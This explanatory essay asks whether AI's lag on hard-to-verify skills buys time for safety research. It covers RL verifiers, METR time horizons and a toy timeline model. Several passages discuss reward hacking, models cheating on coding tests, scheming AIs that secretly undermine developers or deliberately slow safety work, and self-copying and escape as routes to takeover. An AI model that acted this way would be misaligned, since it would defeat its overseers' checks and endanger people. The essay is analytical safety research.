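# Do hard-to-verify skills slow dangerous AI enough to buy time for safety?

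## What makes a task hard to verify, and why that slows AI training

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have improved fastest at programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer in seconds. They have improved more slowly at work that calls for judgment, where no test settles which choice is right, such as planning a company's future or picking a research question worth a year of effort. Some people who work on AI safety hope this lag will hold back the abilities an AI would need to cause a catastrophe, giving safety research time to catch up. The size of the lag has to be measured, but we should expect one because of how companies now train their models.

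A verifier is a test, program, person or other model that scores attempts at a task. A task is checkable if a verifier can score its result quickly, cheaply and reliably. A task is hard to verify, or fuzzy, if it has no clear criterion for success or has one that people apply unreliably.

### How a score trains a model

Developers first train a language model by imitation, teaching it to predict enormous amounts of human text and then to reproduce examples of good work. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts at a task, a verifier scores them, and a training program adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who later ran AI at Tesla, wrote in December 2025 that RL on automatically checked tasks had become "the de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison 2025).

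Suppose a software library for handling dates gives the wrong weekday for 29 February, and a user reports the fault. Developers package the report with a snapshot of the code, an isolated computer and a set of tests to make a training environment, which is a simulated setting with tasks and a verifier. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes how such tasks run. The model reads the report, works on the files over many turns and submits a patch, meaning a set of changes to the code. The scoring program then opens a fresh copy of the computer, resets the code to its starting state, applies the patch, restores the protected test files (so that a model cannot pass by rewriting them) and runs the tests. Without anyone reading the code, the program gives a score of 1 if the tests that failed before the repair now pass and those that passed before still do. Otherwise the score is 0.

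One score teaches a model very little, so developers collect many. A single training step in *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains one model to write tests and another to make repairs, gives the test-writing model 16 reported issues and 8 attempts at each: 128 attempts, with a limit of 900 seconds on every one. The eight attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. A speaker from the RL company Prime Intellect, in a talk on the site of AI Engineer, described the adjustment that follows as one that "nudges the model towards getting higher reward". A common recipe for the nudge is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *CodeMidas* (2026) applies to programming tasks. Stripped to its core, it is

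$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{8}\,(r_i-\bar r)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. *aᵢ* is one of the eight attempts, *rᵢ* is its score, and *r̄* is the average of the eight scores. The last part of the formula is the change in the parameters that would make that attempt more likely. The full recipe also rescales the differences between the scores and their average, and limits the size of each step. If two of the eight patches pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing patch gets a weight of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. The model then becomes more likely to produce patches like the two that passed. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and that issue doesn't change the model.

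In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a model solved 31.9% of 270 issues outside its training set at the first attempt, and 35.2% after training on worked examples. Further RL raised this to 39.6% when the reward covered only correct patches, and to 43.0% when it also covered how well the model checked its own work. Rewarding correctness alone therefore added a modest 4.4 points to imitation, but one experiment is a poor guide to what the largest companies get with far more computing power. *SERA* (2026) comes from a small team that avoided RL because it is unstable and needs elaborate machinery, but the paper also explains why companies use it anyway. A model that learns from a teacher's examples depends on how good the teacher is. RL doesn't have this limit, and at the frontier it may be the only way forward.

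Other tasks have no tests. Suppose a maker of industrial pumps asks a model to recommend whether to buy a rival, enter a new country or do neither. The training procedure again starts with eight different memos, but the scoring program has nothing to run. The developers could wait for the company's profits, but that takes years, the company can follow only one memo, and interest rates will affect the profits as much as the advice does. They could ask consultants to score the memos, but if each memo took an hour, a training step of 128 memos would use more than three working weeks of a consultant's time, and a thousand steps would use about 64 working years. The usual solution, which Kim describes in *Rethinking Verifiability*, is to train a second model to approximate the human scorers and use its scores instead. This saves time and money, but the first model then learns to write whatever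 the second model scores highly, which may be a confident memo, whether or not its advice is right.

### Wei's five conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this contrast. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to check, and the two tasks meet them to very different degrees.

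| Wei's condition | The date library | The pump maker |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes; the calendar settles it | Only in part; owners, staff and lenders want different things |
| Fast: a few seconds to check one solution | Usually seconds or minutes | An hour for an opinion, years for a result |
| Scalable: many checks at the same time | Yes; developers copy the test computer | Barely; every memo needs its own reader |
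| Low noise: the score tracks real quality | Mostly; gaps in the tests let some bad patches through | Weakly; luck and fashion move the score |
| Continuous reward: easy to rank many solutions | No; a patch gets 1 or 0 | In part; consultants can rank memos, but their rankings differ |

The coding task fails the last condition outright, but models have learned to code anyway. Wei argues that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems recovers a graded score. That works as long as some attempts pass. When all eight fail, the pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a nearly correct patch from a hopeless one, as a graded score would.

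Keeping noise low takes more effort than it seems, even in programming. *CodeMidas* cites earlier research in which larger test suites exposed wrong programs that the original tests had passed, and other research in which the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, accepted incorrect patches. Developers therefore check the tests themselves. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a new task qualifies only if the reference solution earns full reward and the untouched starting code earns zero. An AI agent repairs tasks that fail this check, in up to 12 rounds. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the developers had models write several candidate tests for each problem and kept those on which the most models agreed. They also added a block against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task.

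Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these were easy to check. But he concedes that a benchmark failing his first four conditions would struggle to become popular, which weakens the case more than he acknowledges. If hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely catch on, AI has had few chances to succeed or fail at them, so the record is much better evidence that AI learns checkable tasks quickly than that it doesn't learn the others quickly. Wei also doesn't measure the proportionality the law claims. The better argument is the mechanism he describes, in which fast, accurate checks let a developer make many updates that each carry a lot of information.

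Karpathy's own version, from November 2025 (also quoted in Willison 2025), starts from what an AI needs in order to practice a task. The environment must be resettable, so that the AI can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable automatically. Resettability is missing from Wei's list, and the pump maker example fails this test because a company cannot buy a rival eight times from the same starting point. An environment can also have good tests and still be inefficient. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a benchmark of 20 large software builds on which an AI agent may work for up to ten hours. Forty 900-second attempts would fit into ten hours, and the paper's own training included nothing that long.

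### Four obstacles that people run together

"Hard to verify" covers four different troubles, and they call for different remedies.

Some tasks have no agreed criterion for success. Ten editors may disagree about which of two short stories is better without any of them having made a mistake. In an April 2026 post that Willison (2026) quoted, Karpathy contrasted unit tests, which automatically check one piece of a program and return yes or no, with writing, which is much harder to judge explicitly. A developer can hire more editors to get a steadier average of their tastes and train a model towards it, but whether that average is the right target is still in dispute.

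A task can also be hard to verify because human scorers misapply a criterion that everyone accepts. Whether a program has a security hole is a matter of fact, but reviewers can read the program for an hour and miss one. A model trained on their verdicts gets the same reward for closing a hole as for writing one they overlook. Better scorers help, and so do aids to scoring. Kim's example is a separate model that criticises the solution, which reduces the verifier's work.

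Accurate feedback can also arrive too late or cost too much. Wei's example is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can propose it, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Even if everyone agreed on what health is, and a careful trial would give a trustworthy answer, RL needs thousands of answers. Developers are then tempted to use a quick substitute, such as a blood test after a month, and the model learns to propose diets that do well on the blood test, whether or not they improve health.

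Finally, some feedback is dangerous to obtain. The only true test of an emergency plan for a nuclear reactor that has lost its cooling is a real loss of cooling. Engineers use simulators instead, but they cannot be sure the simulators are right in conditions they have never measured. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, has the same problem, because removing oversight from a powerful system to see how it behaves could be dangerous.

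The pump maker has three of these problems at once. Its owners disagree about what they want, its consultants misjudge which plan would achieve it, and the profits arrive years later. Money can pay for more consultants and longer trials, but it does much less to resolve the owners' disagreement.

### Checking and doing are separate difficulties

A task can be easy to do but hard to verify. Sudoku is the opposite, slow to solve and trivial to check. Wei puts adding two 900-digit numbers in the middle, since checking the sum takes about as much work as finding it. He puts essay writing at the hard-to-verify end, since confirming every statement may take longer than writing the essay.

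Arithmetic offers a cleaner example of an answer that is harder to check than to produce. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to tell from the product alone that it is the product of exactly two primes. Someone who is also given the two primes can check this within seconds. The difficulty of checking an answer therefore depends partly on what comes with it.

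How hard a task is to verify also depends on preparation. Kim observes that an answer to a competition mathematics problem is easy to check with the answer key, but nearly as hard to check as the problem is to solve without it. Developers have the key while they train the model, but a user with a new problem does not. Wei calls it front-loading when somebody writes the key or the test cases once so that every later check is easy, and this earlier work is often what makes a task checkable.

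Tests also help after training is over, because a model can guess, check and guess again. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, the company's template software. The agent could check for errors with 974 unit tests and measure speed with a script. After around 120 automated experiments, the software ran its main operations 53% faster. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei discusses, searches in a similar way for answers to individual open problems, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones. The pump maker's adviser has no such tests to help it, either in training or in use.

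The adviser may still be good, since a model trained on a great many strategy memos may write a good one. But its developers have no easy way to confirm that it did, or to improve it further.

### Data, attention and money

Difficulty of verification can't fully explain which tasks AI models fail at. Karpathy told an audience in 2026 that a leading model could restructure a codebase of 100,000 lines, yet would advise a user who wanted to wash a car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is easy to verify, but presumably nobody had trained the model on anything like that question.

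The occasion was AI Ascent, an event that the venture capital firm Sequoia held in San Francisco on 20 April, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). In the transcript, Sequoia's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he puts the uneven pattern of abilities down to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". A longer formula appeared ten days later, in Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*:

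capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

A language model wrote that summary from the transcript and Karpathy's earlier posts. Karpathy did not state the formula on stage, but he read the summary, found no glaring mistakes and published it under his name.

Karpathy's example of data coverage is chess. Models improved sharply at the game between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and he attributed this, repeating something he had read online, to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to the model's pretraining data. If he is right, the ability jumped without any RL on chess. Chess also fits the formula poorly, because it has little commercial value and multiplying by one tiny factor should give a tiny result. Economic value and training attention also overlap, because companies mostly focus on what makes money. The formula therefore works better as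 a list of factors to consider than as a product to calculate.

Money has influenced which environments companies build. Karpathy wrote in the April post that the biggest teams work on programming because it is worth a great deal to business customers. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. They found that mathematics and coding environments came first, and that environments for office work, such as filing reports and handling spreadsheets, are now growing quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists environments modelled on Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year.

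Karpathy concludes that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. For writing, he imagines a council of language models as judges. He finds the code that models write bloated and awkward even when it works, and suspects that their training rewards elegance too weakly or not at all. He sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing this and thinks the companies just haven't done the work yet. A panel of model judges would be fast and scalable, but low noise is harder to guarantee because the judges learned their taste from much the same human writing as the model they score. If the judges share a blind spot, training will push the model toward the flaws they miss.

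## The argument that hard-to-verify skills buy safety time

If AI goes on improving faster at programming than at decisions like the pump maker's, the gap could matter a good deal for catastrophic risk. The catastrophes people worry about are mainly of two sorts. An AI system could escape its developers' control and take power for itself, or people could use AI to kill on a very large scale. Either one looks like a project that takes judgment, so a model that codes brilliantly and plans badly might not pull it off. The hope that this buys time for safety research rests on four premises:

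1. AI systems improve more slowly on hard-to-verify tasks than on checkable ones.
2. Causing a catastrophe requires doing some hard-to-verify tasks well.
3. Neither human partners nor large amounts of checkable work can stand in for an AI's missing judgment.
4. The lag slows safety work less than it slows the danger.

Without the last premise, all that follows is that catastrophe would come later. People might be no better prepared for it when it came.

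### What would refute each premise

The lag in premise 1 can be measured, and the next section goes through the numbers. Wei's law predicts it, and Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), reports that the taste and judgment of AI systems are improving substantially more slowly than their general skill at carrying out long tasks. The premise would be false if scores on judgment tasks rose as fast as scores on checkable ones, perhaps because skill learned on the checkable tasks carried over. It would also be weakened if the gap had little to do with verification. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* searched transcripts from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, for task properties that explain where AI agents are strong. It found little or no support for any of the properties it tested,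 but attributes this mostly to the data and the method.

A lack of visible progress wouldn't confirm the lag either. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes an experiment that was far beyond the models of 2023. Each generation of models got a bit further but still failed to reproduce the whole experiment, so anyone who recorded only success or failure would have seen no progress. Models' judgment could be improving unnoticed in the same way.

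Premise 2 covers every route to catastrophe, so a single route made entirely of checkable steps would refute it. Self-copying is an obvious candidate for such a route, because a model that copies itself to an outside computer soon finds out whether the copy runs. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that we should assume every model will be capable of escape and self-reproduction, and that safety shouldn't rely on those being difficult. He describes this as partly a conservative assumption, so it is weak evidence about what models can do now. Escape also isn't a catastrophe by itself, because an escaped model would still have to cause harm while people tried to stop it, and the hope is that this takes judgment.

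The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives this argument some support. He expects that AIs capable of causing a loss of control could also do alignment research as well as top human experts, and he notes that rogue AIs would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves eventually. If he is right, taking over the world requires at least as much judgment as making AI safe. But his claim is about AIs that take control, and a person who wants to spread a disease has no alignment problem to solve.

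Premise 3 rules out two substitutes, a human partner and a large quantity of checkable work. A human partner could be enough if an attacker already has good judgment and lacks only the technical labour that an AI can supply. A later section discusses how often that happens. On the second substitute, Greenblatt's experience is evidence against the premise. When he tried to automate small AI safety experiments, the AI's poor judgment was the biggest obstacle, but he often got round it by having the AI do the project much more thoroughly, which he describes as doing more low-value work. The system could then complete chunks that might take an unaided human between a day and a few weeks.

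He also considers an extreme hypothetical in which AIs do easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than humans, but their other skills stay as they are. He thinks AI research would still accelerate massively, probably by a very different mechanism from today's, such as huge numbers of tiny experiments. At realistic skill levels he expects much less acceleration, since AI companies would quickly run into some other bottleneck. Refuting premise 3 would require evidence that this sort of brute force works on something dangerous, where mistakes may not show up in a test.

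Premise 4 fails if safety work takes more judgment than an AI needs to be dangerous, or if AI is slower to acquire the kind of judgment that safety work takes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research, which is work on making AI more able. Capabilities researchers can run a benchmark, change the training and run it again, whereas alignment researchers have no such safe test and must judge what indirect evidence implies. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* holds that handing safety work over to AIs requires them to be competent at messy, conceptually confusing, hard-to-check work.

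These arguments cover only part of the comparison. Capabilities research is one source of danger, but an attack on a power grid involves a different mixture of tasks. Safety work also includes more than alignment research. Fixing holes in software, for example, is much easier to check than deciding whether a model is honest. Even if Bowkis and colleagues are right about alignment, the lag could still help against hackers.

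### Only a relative delay helps

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, opens with the question of whether AI can speed up alignment research as fast as capabilities research. A footnote corrects this question because the two kinds of progress have no common unit. The relevant question is whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability by the time that level exists.

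A small model shows why this matters. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that reaching a dangerous capability takes an amount *C* of checkable work and an amount *J* of judgment work, both measured in the years a human team would need without AI. Safety needs its own amounts of each. AI does checkable work at *a* times human speed and judgment work at *b* times human speed, so either project takes

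$$T=\frac{C}{a}+\frac{J}{b}$$

years. Let *a* be 10 and *b* be 1, meaning that AI speeds up checkable work tenfold and judgment not at all. If danger needs 8 units of checkable work and 2 of judgment, it arrives after 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 years. If safety needs 4 and 6, it takes 0.4 + 6 = 6.4 years. Both would have taken ten years without AI. AI has brought both forward, but it has brought danger forward by much more, and the world spends 3.6 years with the danger and without the safety.

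If the proportions are reversed, danger needs 2 units of checkable work and 8 of judgment, while safety needs 6 and 4. Danger then takes 8.2 years and safety 4.6, which leaves 3.6 years to spare. But if attackers already have 6 of the 8 units of judgment, only 2 remain, and danger arrives after 2.2 years.

| Case | Danger needs (checkable, judgment) | Safety needs (checkable, judgment) | Years to danger and to safety, *b* = 1 | Years to danger and to safety, *b* = 10 |
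|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety needs more judgment | 8, 2 | 4, 6 | 2.8 and 6.4 | 1 and 1 |
| Danger needs more judgment | 2, 8 | 6, 4 | 8.2 and 4.6 | 1 and 1 |
| Danger needs more, but attackers already have 6 units | 2, 2 | 6, 4 | 2.2 and 4.6 | 0.4 and 1 |

In the right-hand column, AI is equally fast at both kinds of work, so there is no lag. Every project then takes one year, except the skilled attackers' project, which takes 0.4 years because they have less left to do.

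When the two projects involve the same total amount of work, as they do in the first two rows, the safety margin is

$$T_{\text{danger}}-T_{\text{safety}}=(J_{\text{danger}}-J_{\text{safety}})\left(\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{a}\right)$$

The second bracket is positive whenever AI is faster at checkable work than at judgment, so the sign of the margin depends on which side needs more judgment. A bigger lag makes the margin larger without changing its sign. Suppose AI tools hindered judgment and *b* fell to 0.5. In the first row, danger would move from 2.8 years to 4.8, but safety would move from 6.4 years to 12.4, and the unprotected period would grow from 3.6 years to 7.6.

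Faster progress on checkable work doesn't let the slower side catch up. Under Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about parallel computers, if a fraction *f* of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can't be sped up by more than a factor of 1/*f*. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies this law to office work, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models people working with AI, with *f* as the share of a task that needs human judgment. In the first row, judgment makes up a fifth of the dangerous work and three fifths of the safety work, so even if checkable work were infinitely fast, the dangerous work would still take 2 years and the safety work 6.

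Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part has to be done the slow way. But an attacker might be able to replace each unit of judgment with *k* units of checkable work, for instance by trying many mediocre plans instead of choosing one good one. This takes *k*/*a* years instead of 1/*b*, so it saves time whenever *k* is less than *a*/*b*, which is 10 here. In the second row, if *k* is 5, the 8 units of judgment become 40 units of checkable work, and danger arrives after 4.2 years, just before safety at 4.6. Safety researchers would finish in 2.6 years if they could make the same trade. They may be less able to, because a mistake about whether a powerful AI is safe may be final, whereas an attacker can often try another plan after one fails. If *a* rose to 100, the trade would save time for any *k* below 100, so progress in programming could erode the protection even if AI judgment never improved.

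The model's least realistic feature is that it treats the speeds as constant. Suppose in the second row that each side does its checkable work first, and that after three years AI becomes as good at judgment as at everything else, so that *b* jumps to 10. The safety project then finishes after about 3.2 years and the dangerous project after about 3.5. Safety's lead shrinks from 3.6 years to about four months because AI's lag in judgment ended before the safety work was done. It matters less that the model assumes the two kinds of work happen one after the other. If they ran side by side, each project would take as long as its longer part, and the same side would win in every row with *b* = 1.

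Some safety work doesn't speed up with AI. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* gives examples such as arguing for a pause in AI development, raising money for a promising alignment technique and developing technology to verify how computing power is used. Suppose a system of international inspections would take four years to set up however good the AI was. In the first row, danger arrives after 1 year without a lag and after 2.8 years with one, so the inspections would be ready 3 years too late without the lag and 1.2 years too late with it. The lag that hurts alignment research in that row therefore helps the inspectors, because it doesn't slow their work.

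*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, proposes making AIs able to fully automate safety work earlier relative to when they pass more dangerous milestones. One way is to improve their reasoning on questions without a clear answer. That would work in the first row of the table, where raising *b* from 1 to 10 closes the whole gap. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* objects that much the same weaknesses hold up AI research, so better reasoning would also bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time for work that depends on calendar time. It also predicts that trust, more than skill, will limit how much alignment research people can hand to AIs. People who rely mostly on inspections and pauses should want the lag in hard-to-verify skills to last, but those who rely mostly on automated alignment research have much less reason to,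 unless they think dangerous capabilities require more judgment than alignment does.

### Carlsmith's comfort and its limits

Carlsmith also arrives at the lag, but he starts from alignment research. He wants AIs to do this research and worries that people won't be able to tell whether it is any good. An AI might flatter its evaluators' biases, cheat in ways that earn good marks, or produce work they don't know how to judge. But he observes that these problems aren't unique to alignment. Models already cheat on the kinds of coding task that capabilities research depends on. A company that asks its AIs for a plan to build human-level AI might also get one that fails because it plays to the company's own mistaken ideas.

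Carlsmith finds this comforting for two reasons. To the extent that evaluation is a bottleneck, it slows the loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Companies also have strong economic reasons to remove the bottleneck, since they want AIs to design products, plan business strategy and cure cancer, all of which are hard to evaluate. If they learn to evaluate automated biology, he thinks the same techniques would plausibly carry over to alignment.

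In the model, *b* is low for danger as well as for safety, and a lot of money will go into raising it. That is welcome, but it doesn't show whether danger or safety requires more judgment, and Carlsmith himself gives several reasons not to take too much comfort from it.

If bad evaluation spoils a training run, the company can try again, but it might not get a second chance if its argument that a powerful AI is safe turns out to be flawed. Ways to evaluate hard-to-verify work could also come too late. A company might focus on automating AI research and largely neglect biology, so that most of a rapid acceleration in AI was over before anyone had learned to evaluate automated science. Or it might train models on easily measured tasks until their general ability carried over to tasks that are harder to judge. Carlsmith thinks this could require much more powerful systems, which carry a greater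 risk of scheming, or secretly working against their developers.

He thinks the most important limit is that alignment research may be harder to evaluate than the other fields, particularly its conceptual parts, which no experiment can yet test. This is the same claim as premise 4. If he is right, the first row of the table is more accurate than the second, at least for the danger from faster AI research.

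Scheming weakens the comparison further, because scheming AIs might deliberately make some fields harder to automate than others. In the model, this would give safety a lower *b* than danger. If safety's judgment work alone ran at half speed in the second row, where safety has its best result, safety would take 0.6 + 8 = 8.6 years while danger still took 8.2, and safety would lose its lead. The argument therefore depends on an assumption about the AIs' honesty as well as on how hard the work is.

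### When a capability arrives and when people use it

The times in the model are arrival times. A capability arrives when some existing AI system can do the task under good conditions. It comes into use when somebody gets the system to do the task and acts on the result, which can be much later. The delay before arrival and the delay between arrival and use should be treated separately because different things end them.

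Greenblatt's post shows how far a model's abilities can exceed what most users get from it. He wrote a scaffold, a program around the model that hands out subtasks and keeps the work going, because an early model he used would often skip large parts of a job. With it, publicly available models completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two big programming projects. He spent an hour or two writing the initial guidance, much of which he could reuse, and gave some reminders along the way. He concluded that simple improvements to scaffolding could make AI much more useful than the AI the public was generally using.

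A delay in use is poor protection. Overcoming it may need only one capable person and some ordinary software, whereas overcoming a delay in arrival takes a new training run, which may be very expensive and, for judgment, may need a verifier that nobody has. Developers who test a model with a weak scaffold may also wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability.

People can also make the opposite mistake and conclude too soon that AI has a skill. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes the essay *AI as Normal Technology* on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The essay points out that this reveals remarkably little about whether the model could practise law, since the exam overweights knowledge and underweights skills that are hard to test in a standardised format. When the skill is a dangerous one, this mistake is reassuring, because the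 model is less capable than it seems. A high score on hacking puzzles, for example, could overstate what a model can do to a real company, because the puzzles leave out the parts of hacking that need judgment.

Safety has the same two delays, and they may be longer. Carlsmith thinks that for at least some period before any loss of control, somebody would probably have AIs capable of top-level alignment research. He is most concerned that this ability will exist but people will fail to elicit it safely, because they lack the data, the effort or a way to evaluate the results. An attacker needs only one working use of a capability, whereas a safety technique may need to reach every company training frontier models, and it has to arrive before the next generation of models. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that even if AIs do most or all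 of the alignment work, the time they have at each stage to make the next one safe still matters.

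## How far AI lags on hard-to-verify tasks, and whether the lag is shrinking

Under Premise 1, AI improves more slowly on hard-to-verify tasks than on checkable ones. Most of the evidence people offer for this shows how good models are now, not how fast they are improving. For example, models write good code today but poor strategy memos. They may still be improving at strategy as fast as at coding, in which case the skill arrives after a fixed delay. If they are improving faster at strategy, the delay shrinks.

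### How METR measures a time horizon

The usual measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, normally 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the successful ones set the length of most tasks. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, a program scored the attempts, and the researchers fitted a curve for each model:

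$$p=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter. A model with a ten-hour horizon would therefore succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about two hours.

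From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 131 days, a little over four months, since 2023. In May 2026, METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had.

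The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if those times were wrong by as much as people's times differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Tenfold increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-fitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

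We can learn little about judgment from these numbers, because the original suite included only tasks that a program could score. Kwa and colleagues looked for a hint by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is weak evidence against premise 1, since the messy tasks also had automatic scorers and the models date from early 2025 or before.

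### Greenblatt's twentyfold gap

In an April 2026 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimated AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't require ideas that aren't already on the internet, such as building a faster drop-in replacement for an existing program. He put the 50% horizon on these tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, and he thought a ratio well over 100 was plausible. He had expected a ratio of about 4. He guessed that public models could do between a month and several years of human work on such tasks, with a far shorter horizon at 90% success.

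These are one researcher's estimates. They rest on his own trials, on a C compiler that Claude wrote with almost no human help, and on results that other groups had not yet published. He admits that his views on timing changed from week to week.

Greenblatt's explanation is that checkability helps both when a company is developing a model and when the model is working. During development, it supplies rewards for RL and gives the company a number to improve. While working, the model can test its program, as the agent that sped up Shopify's software did, and can even write the tests itself. Because it keeps repairing the program until the tests pass, a bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt sorts tasks into three levels on this basis. The examples here are added to his list.

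| Level | Can developers score it for training? | Can the AI check itself as it works? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Rewriting a program that comes with a full set of tests |
| 2 | Yes | Not easily | A mathematics problem whose answer key only the developers hold |
| 3 | Not easily | Not easily | The pump maker's memo |

He thinks the gap between levels 1 and 2 is much larger than the gap between levels 2 and 3. If he's right, much of the apparent lag in judgment reflects the advantage of being able to retry. METR's original tasks all came with automatic scorers, so none is at level 3, and the factor of 20 mostly describes a gap among tasks that developers can score.

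Another of his estimates is a better clue to the lag in ordinary work. He put AI's time horizon on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies at a half or a third of its horizon on METR's suite, and he didn't think that gap was growing quickly.

Greenblatt's tentative explanation for why taste improves more slowly than general skill is that it seems to come either from pretraining (learning to predict text) or from RL in the particular field, and transfers poorly between fields. He estimates that pretraining progress is perhaps two or three times slower than AI progress overall, so taste would improve at a half or a third of the general pace outside the fields where companies do a lot of RL. But he expected unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026 and thought these obstacles might shrink rapidly.

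His recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. He expected 4 where he now sees 20, and he expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI. Both errors concern progress that is comparatively easy to measure, so they don't show that he is wrong about taste.

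### Turning a ratio into months

A factor of 20 sounds enormous, but what matters for safety time is how long the harder skill takes to arrive. Suppose the horizon on harder tasks is *R* times shorter than on checkable ones and doubles every *d* months. It reaches today's checkable level after

$$D=d\,\log_2 R$$

months. With *R* at 20 and *d* at 4, roughly METR's rate, that is about 17 months. With *R* at 2 or 3, Greenblatt's figure for ordinary tasks inside AI companies, it is 4 to 6 months.

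This assumes that AI improves on the harder tasks at METR's pace, contrary to premise 1. The next table uses a range of invented doubling times for the harder tasks. In every row, the time horizon on checkable tasks doubles every four months and starts 20 times longer than on the harder tasks.

| Harder tasks double every | Ratio after two years | Months until harder tasks reach today's checkable level |
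|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 160 | 35 |
| 4 months | 20 | 17 |
| 3 months | 5 | 13 |

All three rows start from the same gap in level, so we can't tell which row we are in by measuring that gap once. Only the top row fits premise 1. In the bottom row, the harder tasks catch up after a little over four years.

The ratio can also grow without giving safety work any more time. Greenblatt thinks progress on easily checked software tasks is already faster than exponential, because a model that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes has no obvious limit on how long a job it can finish. If so, the ratio would grow even if judgment kept improving at its old rate, and the dangerous skill would arrive no later than before.

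### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Programming offers a rare chance to compare automatic and human verification of the same work. SWE-bench Verified, a vetted coding benchmark, scores repairs to open-source projects by running tests. In practice, the maintainers responsible for each project's code decide whether to merge a change. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without telling them who or what had written each one.

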